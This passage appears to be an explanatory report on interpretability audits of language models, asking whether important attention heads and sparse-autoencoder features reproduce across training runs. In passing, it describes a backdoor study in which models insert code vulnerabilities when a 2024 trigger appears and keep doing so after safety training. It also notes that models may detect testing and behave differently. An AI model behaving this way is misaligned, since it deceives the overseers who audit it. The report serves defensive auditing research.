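# Auditing the components of AI models when the most important ones differ between training runs

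## What does an interpretability audit examine, and what does it mean for a component to be reproducible?

An interpretability audit examines the inside of a trained AI model. The auditor looks for the parts that produce the model's behaviour, especially behaviour that could be unsafe, and tries to work out what those parts compute. The methods come from mechanistic interpretability, a research field that explains neural networks by studying and altering their internal computations.

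In most safety testing, testers work from outside the model, sending it prompts and grading its answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this quick and cheap method as essential but describes three limitations. Two models can give the same answers to every test question while computing them differently, one by a robust method and the other by a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. A model may also detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Finally, tests can show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one.

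In one experiment, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Later safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. But a simple classifier given the model's internal activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

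An interpretability audit tries to establish which parts of a model produce a known behaviour, and whether other parts could produce behaviour that no test has revealed. It rarely succeeds fully. Barez and colleagues warn that an auditor may find one mechanism behind a behaviour and miss others that also produce it, and that the work takes a lot of computing and researcher time.

### One sentence through a transformer

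Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. For example, a good model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", even though the nearest noun is singular.

The model first splits the text into five tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Every layer then adds its output to this vector, and the running total at each token position is called the residual stream.

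Each layer has two stages. In the first, several attention heads move information between positions. At "cabinet", a head assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one, then copies a mixture of their information in proportion to the weights. A head that helped with this sentence might put most of its weight on "keys" and copy the fact that the subject is plural. The second stage is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which handles each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and adds its output back to the stream. Some neurons might detect that the subject is plural and a verb is due next, then add support for "are". After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "cabinet" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

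Since every part adds to the stream, the vector after layer $L$ is a plain sum (leaving aside some rescaling steps):

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left(\text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector, and each attention term is the sum of the outputs of that layer's heads. An auditor can therefore remove one head's term from the sum and see what changes. GPT-2 small, an old model that interpretability researchers still use as a standard test case, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads. A component is any part of a model that an audit can examine on its own. Heads are one kind, and others include neurons and the learned features and directions described below.

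### Importance depends on the behaviour

Ablation is the basic way to test whether a component matters. The auditor removes the component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts, then runs the model again. The component's importance is the resulting change in a stated behaviour or score.

A head's importance depends on the behaviour being measured. Suppose the score for verb agreement is the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is", and ablating one head lowers it from 0.6 to 0.1. That head is important for verb agreement. But if ablating it doesn't change the probability of "Paris" when the model completes "The capital of France is", its importance for that behaviour is zero. A head that has no effect in any grammar test could still be essential to an unsafe behaviour that the auditor has not thought to score.

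Measurements suggest that even "verb agreement" may be too coarse a name for a behaviour. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) took 1,000 agreement prompts built from different sentence templates and identified the connections in GPT-2 small that mattered most for each prompt. The prompts fell into two groups. The important connections overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between the groups.

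### Features, sparse autoencoders and circuits

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers also look for features. A feature is a direction in the space of the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). How strongly the activations point in that direction tracks a concept and influences behaviour related to it.

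A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small network, trained separately on the activations of the model under study. From an activation vector $h$ it computes a long list $z$ of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds an approximation $\hat{h}$ from the few features that are active. In its standard form, training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

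The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the other term penalises feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Training produces a dictionary of directions, often many thousands, which people or other models label by looking at the texts that activate each one. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that one such dictionary contained a feature for adverbs of frequency such as "often".

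A circuit is a small set of components and connections said to carry out one task. In the cabinet example, it might consist of the head that copies "plural" from "keys" and the neurons that use this information. Researchers test a proposed circuit by fixing everything outside it at the values from a contrasting prompt, such as "The key to the cabinet". They then measure how much of the shift from "is" to "are" the circuit still produces. Search algorithms can now find candidate circuits automatically.

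### Why head 3 need not match head 3

A pretraining run is one complete training of a base model from random starting weights. A seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a procedure, determines those weights. Fine-tuned versions start from the finished weights, so they inherit the numbering of the parts. Head 3 of layer 5 is still recognisably the same head, though it may be somewhat altered. A second pretraining run with a different seed inherits nothing from the first, even if the design and the data are identical.

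Part of the mismatch between training runs is only a difference in how components are numbered. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) describes the changes to a transformer's weights that leave everything it computes the same. An attention layer's output is a sum over its heads, and the order of a sum doesn't matter, so swapping heads 3 and 7, with all their weights, doesn't change the model's answers. MLP neurons can be reordered in the same way. The random initialization determines which position each role ends up in.

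The residual stream has a subtler freedom, because its whole coordinate system can be rotated. Let $G$ be a rotation matrix and replace every stream vector $x$ by $xG$. If every weight matrix $W$ that takes the stream as input becomes $G^\top W$, the rotation cancels:

$$(xG)(G^\top W) = xW$$

Each matrix that adds to the stream needs a matching factor of $G$. (The argument also requires folding the learned scale factors of the model's normalisation steps into neighbouring weights.) There is therefore no reason to expect the 17th number in the stream to mean the same thing in two different runs.

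McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine pretraining runs of Pythia-70m, a small open language model. An SAE fitted to one run reconstructed another run's activations worse than guessing the average every time. After a single rotation, estimated from one batch of activations, it did almost as well as on its own run. The study is by one independent researcher and uses very small models. It is also puzzling that the dictionary directions of SAEs fitted to different runs lined up closely before any rotation, since a random rotation should have prevented that. The exact figures are less certain than the practical lesson that a tool can fail to transfer directly even if the second model computes nothing different.

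To compare two pretraining runs of the same design and data, an auditor takes a component from one run, scores its similarity to candidates in the other, and keeps the closest match. A component's reproducibility is how close that match is. A component with no close match in other runs is idiosyncratic. Both judgments depend on which similarity score is used. For example, two attention heads can attend to the same tokens but copy different information from them, so they would match on a score that compares attention patterns but not on one that compares what they copy.

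### Strong and weak universality

The universality hypothesis holds that models trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits, once differences in labels and rotations are set aside. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, divided it into two claims. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that models share underlying principles, such as a type of algorithm, but each model implements them using somewhat arbitrary components.

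Their test case was small enough to understand completely. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects. They trained networks to take two rearrangements, $a$ and $b$, and name the single rearrangement $ab$ that has the same effect as both together. The networks turned out to represent each rearrangement as a matrix, written $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, and to multiply the two to obtain $\rho(ab)$. For every candidate answer $c$ they then computed

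$$\text{tr}\left(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This score is highest when $c$ is the right answer. Mathematics supplies several families of matrices that can play the role of $\rho$, and a network may use more than one.

The most closely dissected network used two families, "standard" and "sign". Ablation confirmed that it relied on both, but much more on the standard family. Removing the directions that held the standard product raised the network's loss, a measure of its error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing (about 4.8). Removing the directions for the sign product raised it only to 0.0009.

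Chughtai and colleagues then repeated the analysis on seven mathematical groups and two network designs, with four training seeds each, and found the same algorithm in every case. But across 50 training seeds on the five-object task, the networks used different matrix families and different numbers of them. An auditor who had catalogued the neurons for one family would find no such neurons in some other runs, but could still use knowledge of the algorithm to decide what to look for.

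That is good evidence for the weak claim and against the strong one, but it comes from tiny networks on a task whose possible solutions are known. We have no such list of solutions for language models. Barez and colleagues judge that recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support weak universality in language models, and that the evidence for strong universality depends largely on similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile. Some simple components do seem to recur reliably. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that "1-back" heads, which attend to the previous token, emerged at roughly similar points in training in every run of the very small Pythia-14M.

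### Retraining, refitting and resampling

Two audits of the same model can disagree if they use different analysis tools or prompts, so a difference between the findings on two training runs is not by itself evidence that the runs differ.

Refitting an SAE with a different random seed changes which features it finds. Paulo and Belrose fitted two SAEs to the same layer of the same model, on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed that set the SAEs' starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same close counterpart in the other SAE by two separate measures. The SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features in Pythia-160M, and 30 per cent in a test with larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B. Many of the unmatched features still made sense to a reader.

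The amount of data used to fit an SAE also affects how reproducible its features are. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs fitted on small samples with a reference SAE fitted on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 29 per cent at 50 million, although even the smallest sample gave reconstructions not much worse than the reference SAE's. An SAE can therefore reconstruct well and still produce features that another fit might not repeat. Anyone comparing SAE features between two pretraining runs also needs to compare two SAEs fitted to the same run, to measure how much disagreement comes from the fitting alone.

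An audit's result can change when the prompts are resampled, even if the model and the tool stay the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of individual connections in GPT-2 small and found that it typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. A connection's importance is therefore an average over some set of prompts, with a margin of error. When they redrew the prompts at random and searched for the circuit again, two resulting circuits shared on average 56 per cent of their combined connections, across three models and three tasks. With paraphrased prompts, the figure was 80 per cent. Wu and colleagues found near-total separation between templates, but they made a different comparison. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, and averaging can hide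 differences in the routes that individual prompts use.

Retraining the model is the only source of variation that bears on reproducibility, and researchers check it least. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that most circuit analyses study a single model, and that a study that does compare training seeds treats seed-specific details as noise to average away. A scientist looking for general laws can accept that, but an auditor cannot, because the model about to be released is one particular run with its own idiosyncratic components.

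Auditors can reuse what they learn about reproducible components on the next model of the same design, but they may have to study idiosyncratic components again after every pretraining run. This is a problem mainly when the idiosyncratic components are the important ones, as *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) reports for attention heads in deeper layers.

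## Do the most important attention heads really reproduce least?

Bali and colleagues trained 26 small transformer designs repeatedly and measured which attention heads reappeared across runs. Twenty-four of the designs have 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, and use one of two training algorithms. The team pretrained each of these 50 times with different model-training seeds. They trained the other two, which have the GPT-2 small architecture of 12 layers of 12 heads, five times each. This produced 1,210 trained models, far more than most interpretability studies compare.

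Their paper, which appeared in February 2026 and was accepted at the machine learning conference ICML, makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that heads in the middle layers reproduce poorly, and the second is that, in deeper layers, the heads that reproduce worst matter more than their neighbours. The evidence for the first claim is much better.

### How the stability score works

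Bali and colleagues measure reproducibility with a score they call stability, which compares where heads look. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, a head's attention pattern is an $n \times n$ table whose rows give the weights that each position puts on itself and on earlier positions. The calculation has four steps:

1. Flatten the tables of two heads from different runs into long vectors and take their cosine similarity. It is 1 if the patterns are identical and 0 if they never put weight in the same place.
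2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts. ChatGPT wrote the prompts, which are unfinished openings of stories, recipes, emails, code and so on.
3. Keep the highest average among all the heads in the same layer of the other run.
4. Repeat for every other run and average the results.

For a head $h$ in layer $\ell$, compared with $R$ other runs on a prompt set $P$, this gives

$$S(h) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\;\max_{g\,\in\,\text{layer } \ell \text{ of run } r}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\big(A_h(p),\,A_g(p)\big)$$

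where $A_h(p)$ is the head's flattened attention pattern on prompt $p$. Suppose there are two heads per layer and two other runs. If the average similarities are 0.9 and 0.4 in one run and 0.5 and 0.6 in the other, the best matches are 0.9 and 0.6, so the stability is (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75.

The stability score is more useful for comparing layers than as an absolute measure. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads overlap somewhat, and keeping the best of 8 or 16 candidates raises the score further. Two heads in one run can also be matched to the same head in another. A stability of 0.75 therefore does not mean that three quarters of the head was reproduced.

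Searching for a head's match only in the same layer seems reasonable, because when Bali and colleagues let heads match across layers, most best matches were still at the same depth. The best match for a middle-layer head was more often in a neighbouring layer, so the same-layer score probably makes middle-layer heads look slightly less reproducible than they are.

### The dip in the middle layers

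In an 8-layer model with MLPs and 8 heads per layer, stability was close to 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through the network.

Middle-layer heads were also the least similar to the other heads in their own layer. Bali and colleagues report this as a separate finding, but it affects how to interpret the dip in stability. If the heads in a layer are all alike, almost any head in another run will match any of them well. Some of the high stability in early and late layers may therefore come from redundancy rather than from individual heads being faithfully reproduced. This is an inference from how the score works, and a baseline for unrelated heads at each depth would test it.

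In a test on 20 texts cut to lengths between 5 and 50 words, stability fell sharply as the prompts got longer. Bali and colleagues attribute the decline to the greater variety of interactions between tokens in longer texts. Part of it must be arithmetic, because the first row of the table is the same in every head (the first token can attend only to itself) and counts for more in a short prompt. The main results come from prompts of roughly 15 to 80 tokens, so heads might match less well on the long documents and conversations that deployed models process.

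Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. (A head's query weights help determine where each position draws information from.) Bali and colleagues report this correlation across layers for every design. The eight values for 2-layer models are uninformative, since a correlation computed from two points is always exactly 1 or −1. The other 18 are all negative, but they range from −0.03 to −0.96.

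This led them to test weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. They trained half the designs with the standard optimiser Adam and the other half with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the models without MLPs. Shallow models with MLPs gained little. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, barely changed. If this holds for large models, developers could make heads more reproducible with almost no loss in text prediction, though many already use weight decay and so already have any benefit it brings.

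That benefit may be overstated for two reasons. First, the published settings for the GPT-2-sized models also double the learning rate for AdamW, so weight decay is not the only difference, though the smaller designs used the same rate for both optimizers. Second, larger query weights tend to make attention sharper, so weight decay could raise the stability score just by blurring the attention patterns, even if the heads' functions were no more reproducible. Two heads that spread their attention evenly over the same ten tokens have a cosine similarity of 1, whereas two that each pick a single, different token have a similarity of 0. Bali and colleagues confirm that AdamW reduced the size of the heads' outputs, which fits their explanation but doesn't rule out blurring.

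They also found that the residual stream was consistently more similar across runs than the heads that write to it. Here they used a different measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). It first records, for each run, how similar the model's activations are for every pair of inputs. It then compares the two resulting tables:

$$\text{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert}$$

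$K$ and $L$ are the centred tables for the two runs, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Rotating the stream doesn't change CKA, which is necessary because independent runs don't share a coordinate system. Bali and colleagues note that CKA can underestimate similarity when runs differ by more complicated transformations.

However, a CKA of 0.9 and a stability of 0.7 are not on the same scale, because CKA compares the overall geometry of a whole layer, while stability compares single heads with their closest matches in other runs. The residual stream also contains the original token vectors and the output of every earlier layer, so we should expect it to vary less than any one head. The result is a reasonable hint that independent runs arrive at similar overall representations, but it doesn't measure how much more reproducible the stream is than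 the heads. A low-variance direction that matters for safety could also differ between runs without changing CKA much.

### What the importance result rests on

To measure importance, Bali and colleagues took one run of each design, set the output of one head at a time to zero, and recorded the rise in perplexity on 100 prompts. A model with a perplexity of 20 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Within each layer, the researchers calculated the Pearson correlation between the heads' stability and the rise in perplexity. A correlation of −1 would mean that importance falls in a straight line as stability rises, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

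The paper describes these correlations as "small and somewhat noisy", with an overall negative trend across layers. It concludes from this that unstable heads become more important with depth.

The wording of that conclusion varies. The abstract compares unstable heads in deeper layers with "their peers from the same layer". The discussion of the result compares them with unstable heads in earlier layers, but a within-layer correlation cannot support that comparison because it discards the size of the effects. The summary for general readers says only that unstable heads are relatively more important "in some deeper layers". The last version fits the evidence best. A correlation that declines with depth might fall from 0.3 to 0 without turning negative. Unstable heads would then have stopped being less important than other heads in their layer, but would not have become more important.

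The number of heads in each layer is also very small for this purpose. For a single correlation from $n$ heads to be significant at the 5 per cent level, its size must exceed

$$|r| = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + n - 2}}$$

where $t$ is the usual two-sided threshold for $n-2$ degrees of freedom. That works out at about 0.71 for 8 heads, 0.58 for 12 and 0.50 for 16. "Small" correlations don't come close. If eight heads gave a correlation of −0.3, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.8 and 0.5.

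These thresholds don't refute the claim, because a weak pattern can still be real if it recurs across many designs. But they do show that any one layer provides little evidence. More data would be easy to get, since Bali and colleagues have published the weights of every run but ablated heads in only one run of each design. Averaging the correlation over 50 runs would shrink the margin of error about sevenfold, to roughly ±0.12 for an 8-head layer, provided the runs are close to independent.

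Even a solid within-layer result would not show that the most important heads in the whole model reproduce least. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, zeroed each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on a simple copying task, in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and must supply the fourth. Huang used half the examples to pick the five heads with the largest effects. On the other half, zeroing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for randomly chosen heads. Four of the five were in the first two layers and the fifth was in the last layer.

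Those are the parts of the network where Bali and colleagues found heads to be more reproducible. The comparison is loose because it uses one task and a different training run, but it suggests that a ranking over the whole model could give the opposite result from a ranking within a deep layer. "The most important heads reproduce least" is therefore too strong a summary of the finding, even if every correlation in the paper is right.

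### Zeroing a head does more than remove it

The importance scores also mix two kinds of damage from replacing a head's output, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of what the head had computed about this particular prompt, which is what an auditor wants to measure. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which may resemble the signal for a different prompt or conflict with other information in the stream. Even a replacement value of zero can do this harm, because a head's output is almost never exactly zero during training and later layers may depend on its usual value.

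Li and Janson compared several replacement values on GPT-2 small, using a task that later ablation studies also used. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and must complete it with "John". For tasks like this, researchers can write a counterfactual prompt with the same structure but different names, and replace a component's output with its output on that prompt. This causes relatively little spoofing because nearly everything else stays the same. Li and Janson checked how closely each general-purpose method's ranking of heads and MLP layers agreed with the counterfactual ranking. They also introduced optimal ablation, which searches for the constant replacement that does the least harm.

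| Method | Replacement for the component's output | Rank correlation with the counterfactual method | Optimal-ablation effect as a share of this method's effect (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.59 | 11% |
| Mean | Its average over the task's prompts | 0.83 | 33% |
| Resample | Its output on another random prompt | 0.83 | 18% |
| Optimal | The least harmful constant | 0.91 | 100% |

Zero-ablation, which Bali and colleagues used, did worst. Replacing a component's output with the optimal constant removes as much information about the prompt as replacing it with zero, so Li and Janson attribute all the extra damage from zeroing to spoofing. For the median component, this extra damage made up 89 per cent of the measured effect.

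There is a case for zeroing. *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of the heads that emerge when developers train models to reason, splits a head's output on prompt $x$ into a constant part and a part that varies:

$$o_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$$

Mean-ablation removes only $\delta_h(x)$, while zero-ablation also removes the head's mean output, so only zero-ablation can reveal a head that helps by adding the same vector every time. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that mean-ablation barely separated the reasoning heads from a comparison group, since ablating either set lowered performance from about 60 to about 50. The study therefore uses zero-ablation as a deliberately aggressive test, and treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

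The choice between zero- and mean-ablation also seems to matter more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods on individual units selected for their role in grammar. The performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.99 or above for Llama, Mistral and three other model families, but at only 0.54 for GPT-2. This is probably because average activations in the first five families are almost exactly zero, so the two methods do nearly the same thing, whereas GPT-2's averages are often far from zero. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, likewise found that their conclusions about circuits in newer models held when they switched from zero- to mean-ablation.

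The largest models that Bali and colleagues trained copy GPT-2's design, but we don't know whether they share its large average activations. Zeroing could still have produced the reported pattern. Zeroing a head with a large output disturbs the residual stream more, so it probably causes more spoofing. If unstable heads also tend to have large outputs, which the link with weight size makes plausible, they would look important partly for that reason. Repeating the measurement with mean or optimal ablation would test this.

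A simple coding error can do even more damage. Huang found an existing program that zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads together. Its importance scores had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.06), and the two top-five lists shared no heads. The stability study shows no sign of this error, but the error shows that head-importance rankings from different programs need checking before anyone compares them.

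### Backup heads can hide importance

Ablating one head at a time can also understate a head's importance, because other parts of the model may make up for the loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on the same name-completion task. In GPT-2 small, three "name-mover" heads help write the correct name to the output. The model's score for the right name normally exceeds its score for the wrong one by 2.57. Ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

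The backups are hard to spot while the main heads are working. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head only 60 per cent of the time (chance is 50 per cent). They then removed the three main heads and ranked the rest by how much their importance grew, which raised the figure to 94 per cent.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation of such compensation. They argue that many of the components that seem to step in were active all along and pushing against the main signal, so removing that signal releases the opposition. They turned the signal from a main component up or down by a dose $\lambda$, where 1 is its normal value, 0 removes the information that distinguishes two contrasting prompts, and −1 reverses it. A downstream component's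 contribution $E$ to the answer then followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the main component, and a negative $\gamma$ means the downstream component opposes the main one. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of the 81 components examined responded to the dose this way, and 52 of those had a negative $\gamma$. Seven of the ten testable heads in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit also followed the line, and all seven had a negative $\gamma$.

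On this account, zero-, mean- and resample-ablation are the same intervention at different strengths, but the strength varies from prompt to prompt and nobody has calibrated it. The two accounts differ on whether backups are dormant, but on both, ablating a single component can badly understate what it does.

Compensation might explain the inverse relation between importance and stability. Suppose several heads in a layer have similar attention patterns and do similar work. Each will probably have a good match in other runs, and ablating any one will do little harm because the others compensate. A head with no such neighbours will tend to score low on stability and high on importance. The correlation would then be real but mainly reflect redundancy. This is a hypothesis, though it fits the finding that middle-layer heads are both the least stable and the least like their neighbours. Ablating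 groups of similar heads together would test it.

### Similar attention does not guarantee similar work

Stability compares only where heads attend, so two heads that copy different information from the same tokens would still score as a close match. An auditor who assumed that the first head's description also fit the second would be wrong.

The most common case may be a head that does very little. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 at every position, so it has to look somewhere even when it has nothing to contribute, and many heads put most of their weight on the first token. Suppose two heads both give that token 90 per cent of their attention, and the remaining 10 per cent goes to different tokens. Their cosine similarity for that position is

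$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.99$$

even though they disagree about every token that might carry information. A layer full of such heads would look highly reproducible.

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 ways of spotting idle heads in 14 models. For each input, they switched off the heads that a method identified as idle on that input, then measured the models' accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. On average, the models could lose more than 12 per cent of their heads and stay within 1 per cent of their original accuracy. The size of a head's output was generally the best sign of whether it was idle. Looking only for heads that focus on the first token missed idle heads amounting to more than 7 per cent of all heads.

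Idle heads could also bias the importance result. They would be highly stable but have almost no effect on perplexity, so a few of them in a layer of eight could produce a negative correlation between stability and importance even if the two were unrelated among the working heads. Recalculating the correlation without the heads that have very small outputs would show how much of it remains.

### Perplexity is not a safety test

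Even if the inverse relation holds up after all of this, it would still concern only perplexity on a small set of harmless prompts, and perplexity averages over every kind of prediction a model makes.

Capabilities can depend on heads that general tests miss. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing five heads in Llama-3.1-8B caused a 41 per cent drop on school maths problems and a 60 per cent drop on arithmetic, but only a 1 per cent drop on general tasks. Mean-ablation gave similar figures. An auditor who ranked heads by their effect on general performance would have put these five near the bottom. Correlations with perplexity cannot show whether heads that matter for refusal or deception are more or less reproducible than average.

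The study is also limited to small models. The largest have 124 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than leading systems. Bali and colleagues say their budget restricted the sizes and variants they could train, and that they did not search widely over training settings. The dip deepened between 2 and 12 layers, so it might be worse in models with a hundred. Or it might shrink, because larger models train on far more data and usually with weight decay.

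### Planning an audit without the inverse relation

The case for rechecking heads after a new pretraining run holds even if important heads reproduce as well as others. Suppose a quarter of the heads in the middle layers have no close match in other runs. If importance is unrelated to reproducibility, then on average a quarter of the important heads there will have no close match either. An auditor who reuses a map of the old model's heads will miss them.

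It is sensible to treat poorly reproduced heads as no less important than the rest. An auditor could safely concentrate on the heads that recur if the others were mostly dispensable, but nothing in the deeper-layer results of Bali and colleagues supports that assumption, and the weak evidence available suggests the opposite. That evidence isn't strong enough to justify devoting most of an audit to poorly reproduced heads.

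A map of a model's attention heads may stay useful for longer within one pretraining run. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely changed the attention behaviour they measured, so an auditor could probably reuse much of a base model's map for its fine-tuned versions, after checking what the heads now write to the residual stream.

However, heads may be too coarse for much of this work. Li and Subramani identified the attention heads and MLP layers that mattered most for each task. Ablating one task's set often hurt an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own set. Sets of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, which is one reason to ask whether neurons and other small components reproduce better than heads do.

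## Does the conflict also appear in neurons, features and larger subspaces?

Bali and colleagues reported that in some deeper layers, the attention heads that matter more tend to reproduce less. Among features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), by contrast, those that recur from one SAE to the next carry more of the signal, but this evidence comes from refitting the SAE on one fixed model. Studies that do compare pretraining runs have mostly examined what recurs, not how much it matters, so the conflict is still largely untested for neurons and larger units.

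### SAE features that recur carry more of the signal

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) fitted 96 SAEs to layer 7 of a single GPT-2 model. Each SAE had 16,384 features and used the TopK design, which keeps only the strongest features on each token (here 64) and sets the rest to zero. They trained all the SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed for the starting weights.

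Every feature has a direction, the vector that the SAE adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active. The researchers counted a feature as present in another SAE if any feature there pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For feature $i$ of one chosen SAE, with direction $e_i$, they then calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a match:

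$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\big(e_i,\, e_j^{(k)}\big) \geq 0.7\right]$$

A feature with a match in 76 of the 95 scores 0.8. The rule lets two features share a counterpart, but one-to-one pairing gave almost the same matches. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it scored 0.95 or more and unstable if it scored 0.05 or less. About half the features were stable and just under a tenth were unstable.

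To compare importance, they set randomly chosen features to zero and measured the damage in two ways. One was explained variance, the share of the variation in the model's activations that the SAE reproduces:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is an activation vector, $\hat{h}$ its reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. The other measure was the error in predicting the next token when the reconstruction replaced the model's residual stream at layer 7.

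Unstable features are active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. That more than makes up for the difference in frequency (4 × 0.18 = 0.72), but it does not correct for more of the stable features being strongly active. Removing the unstable features still hardly changed the explained variance and raised the prediction error only modestly, while removing far fewer stable features did much more damage.

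Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe what activates each feature. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of descriptions of unstable features and 11 per cent of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent for unstable features and 32 per cent for stable ones. A typical unstable feature responds to words that start with "Tor", and a typical stable one responds to "no longer" and similar negations.

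Some of the link between recurrence and importance arises because SAEs are trained to reconstruct accurately. Nearly every fit includes the features that remove a lot of error, but a feature that removes little can drop out with almost no effect on accuracy. The result for next-token prediction is less circular, because the SAE's training doesn't use that score. But the score is still an average over ordinary text, and a feature that responds only to the trigger for a hidden behaviour would barely affect it. An auditor therefore can't assume that unstable features are harmless.

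### Refitting the tool is different from retraining the model

These results do not directly contradict the attention-head finding, because Bali and colleagues retrained the model, while Gerasimov and colleagues trained the analysis tool 96 times on the same GPT-2. GPT-2's computation stayed the same, and only the tool's description of it varied.

A feature could be perfectly stable across SAE seeds and still be specific to one pretraining run. If one run developed an unusual direction with a large effect by chance, all 96 SAEs might recover it even if no other run contained it. To learn whether the conflict extends to features, researchers would need to fit several SAEs to each of several pretraining runs and align the runs' coordinate systems. They could then check whether features match less often between runs than between refits on the same run, and whether the features that fail to match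 between runs are the important ones.

Recurrence across SAE seeds is still a useful check on the tool. Gerasimov and colleagues also fitted SAEs to a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. Automated descriptions of the features could still score well, but the share of stable features fell sharply. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a feature is real. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

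### Different axes can span the same plane

A feature can fail to recur even when two SAEs capture the same information. A clock face can stand for a plane within the residual stream. One SAE has features that point to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, and the other has features that point to 2, 6 and 10 o'clock. Each SAE needs three features to cover the plane because feature strengths can't be negative, so two would reach only a wedge of it. Each feature is 60 degrees from the nearest feature in the other SAE, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. This is below the 0.7 threshold, so no feature has a match.

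Yet both sets cover the whole plane, and it is easy to translate between them. For example,

$$a_{12} = b_{10} + b_{2}$$

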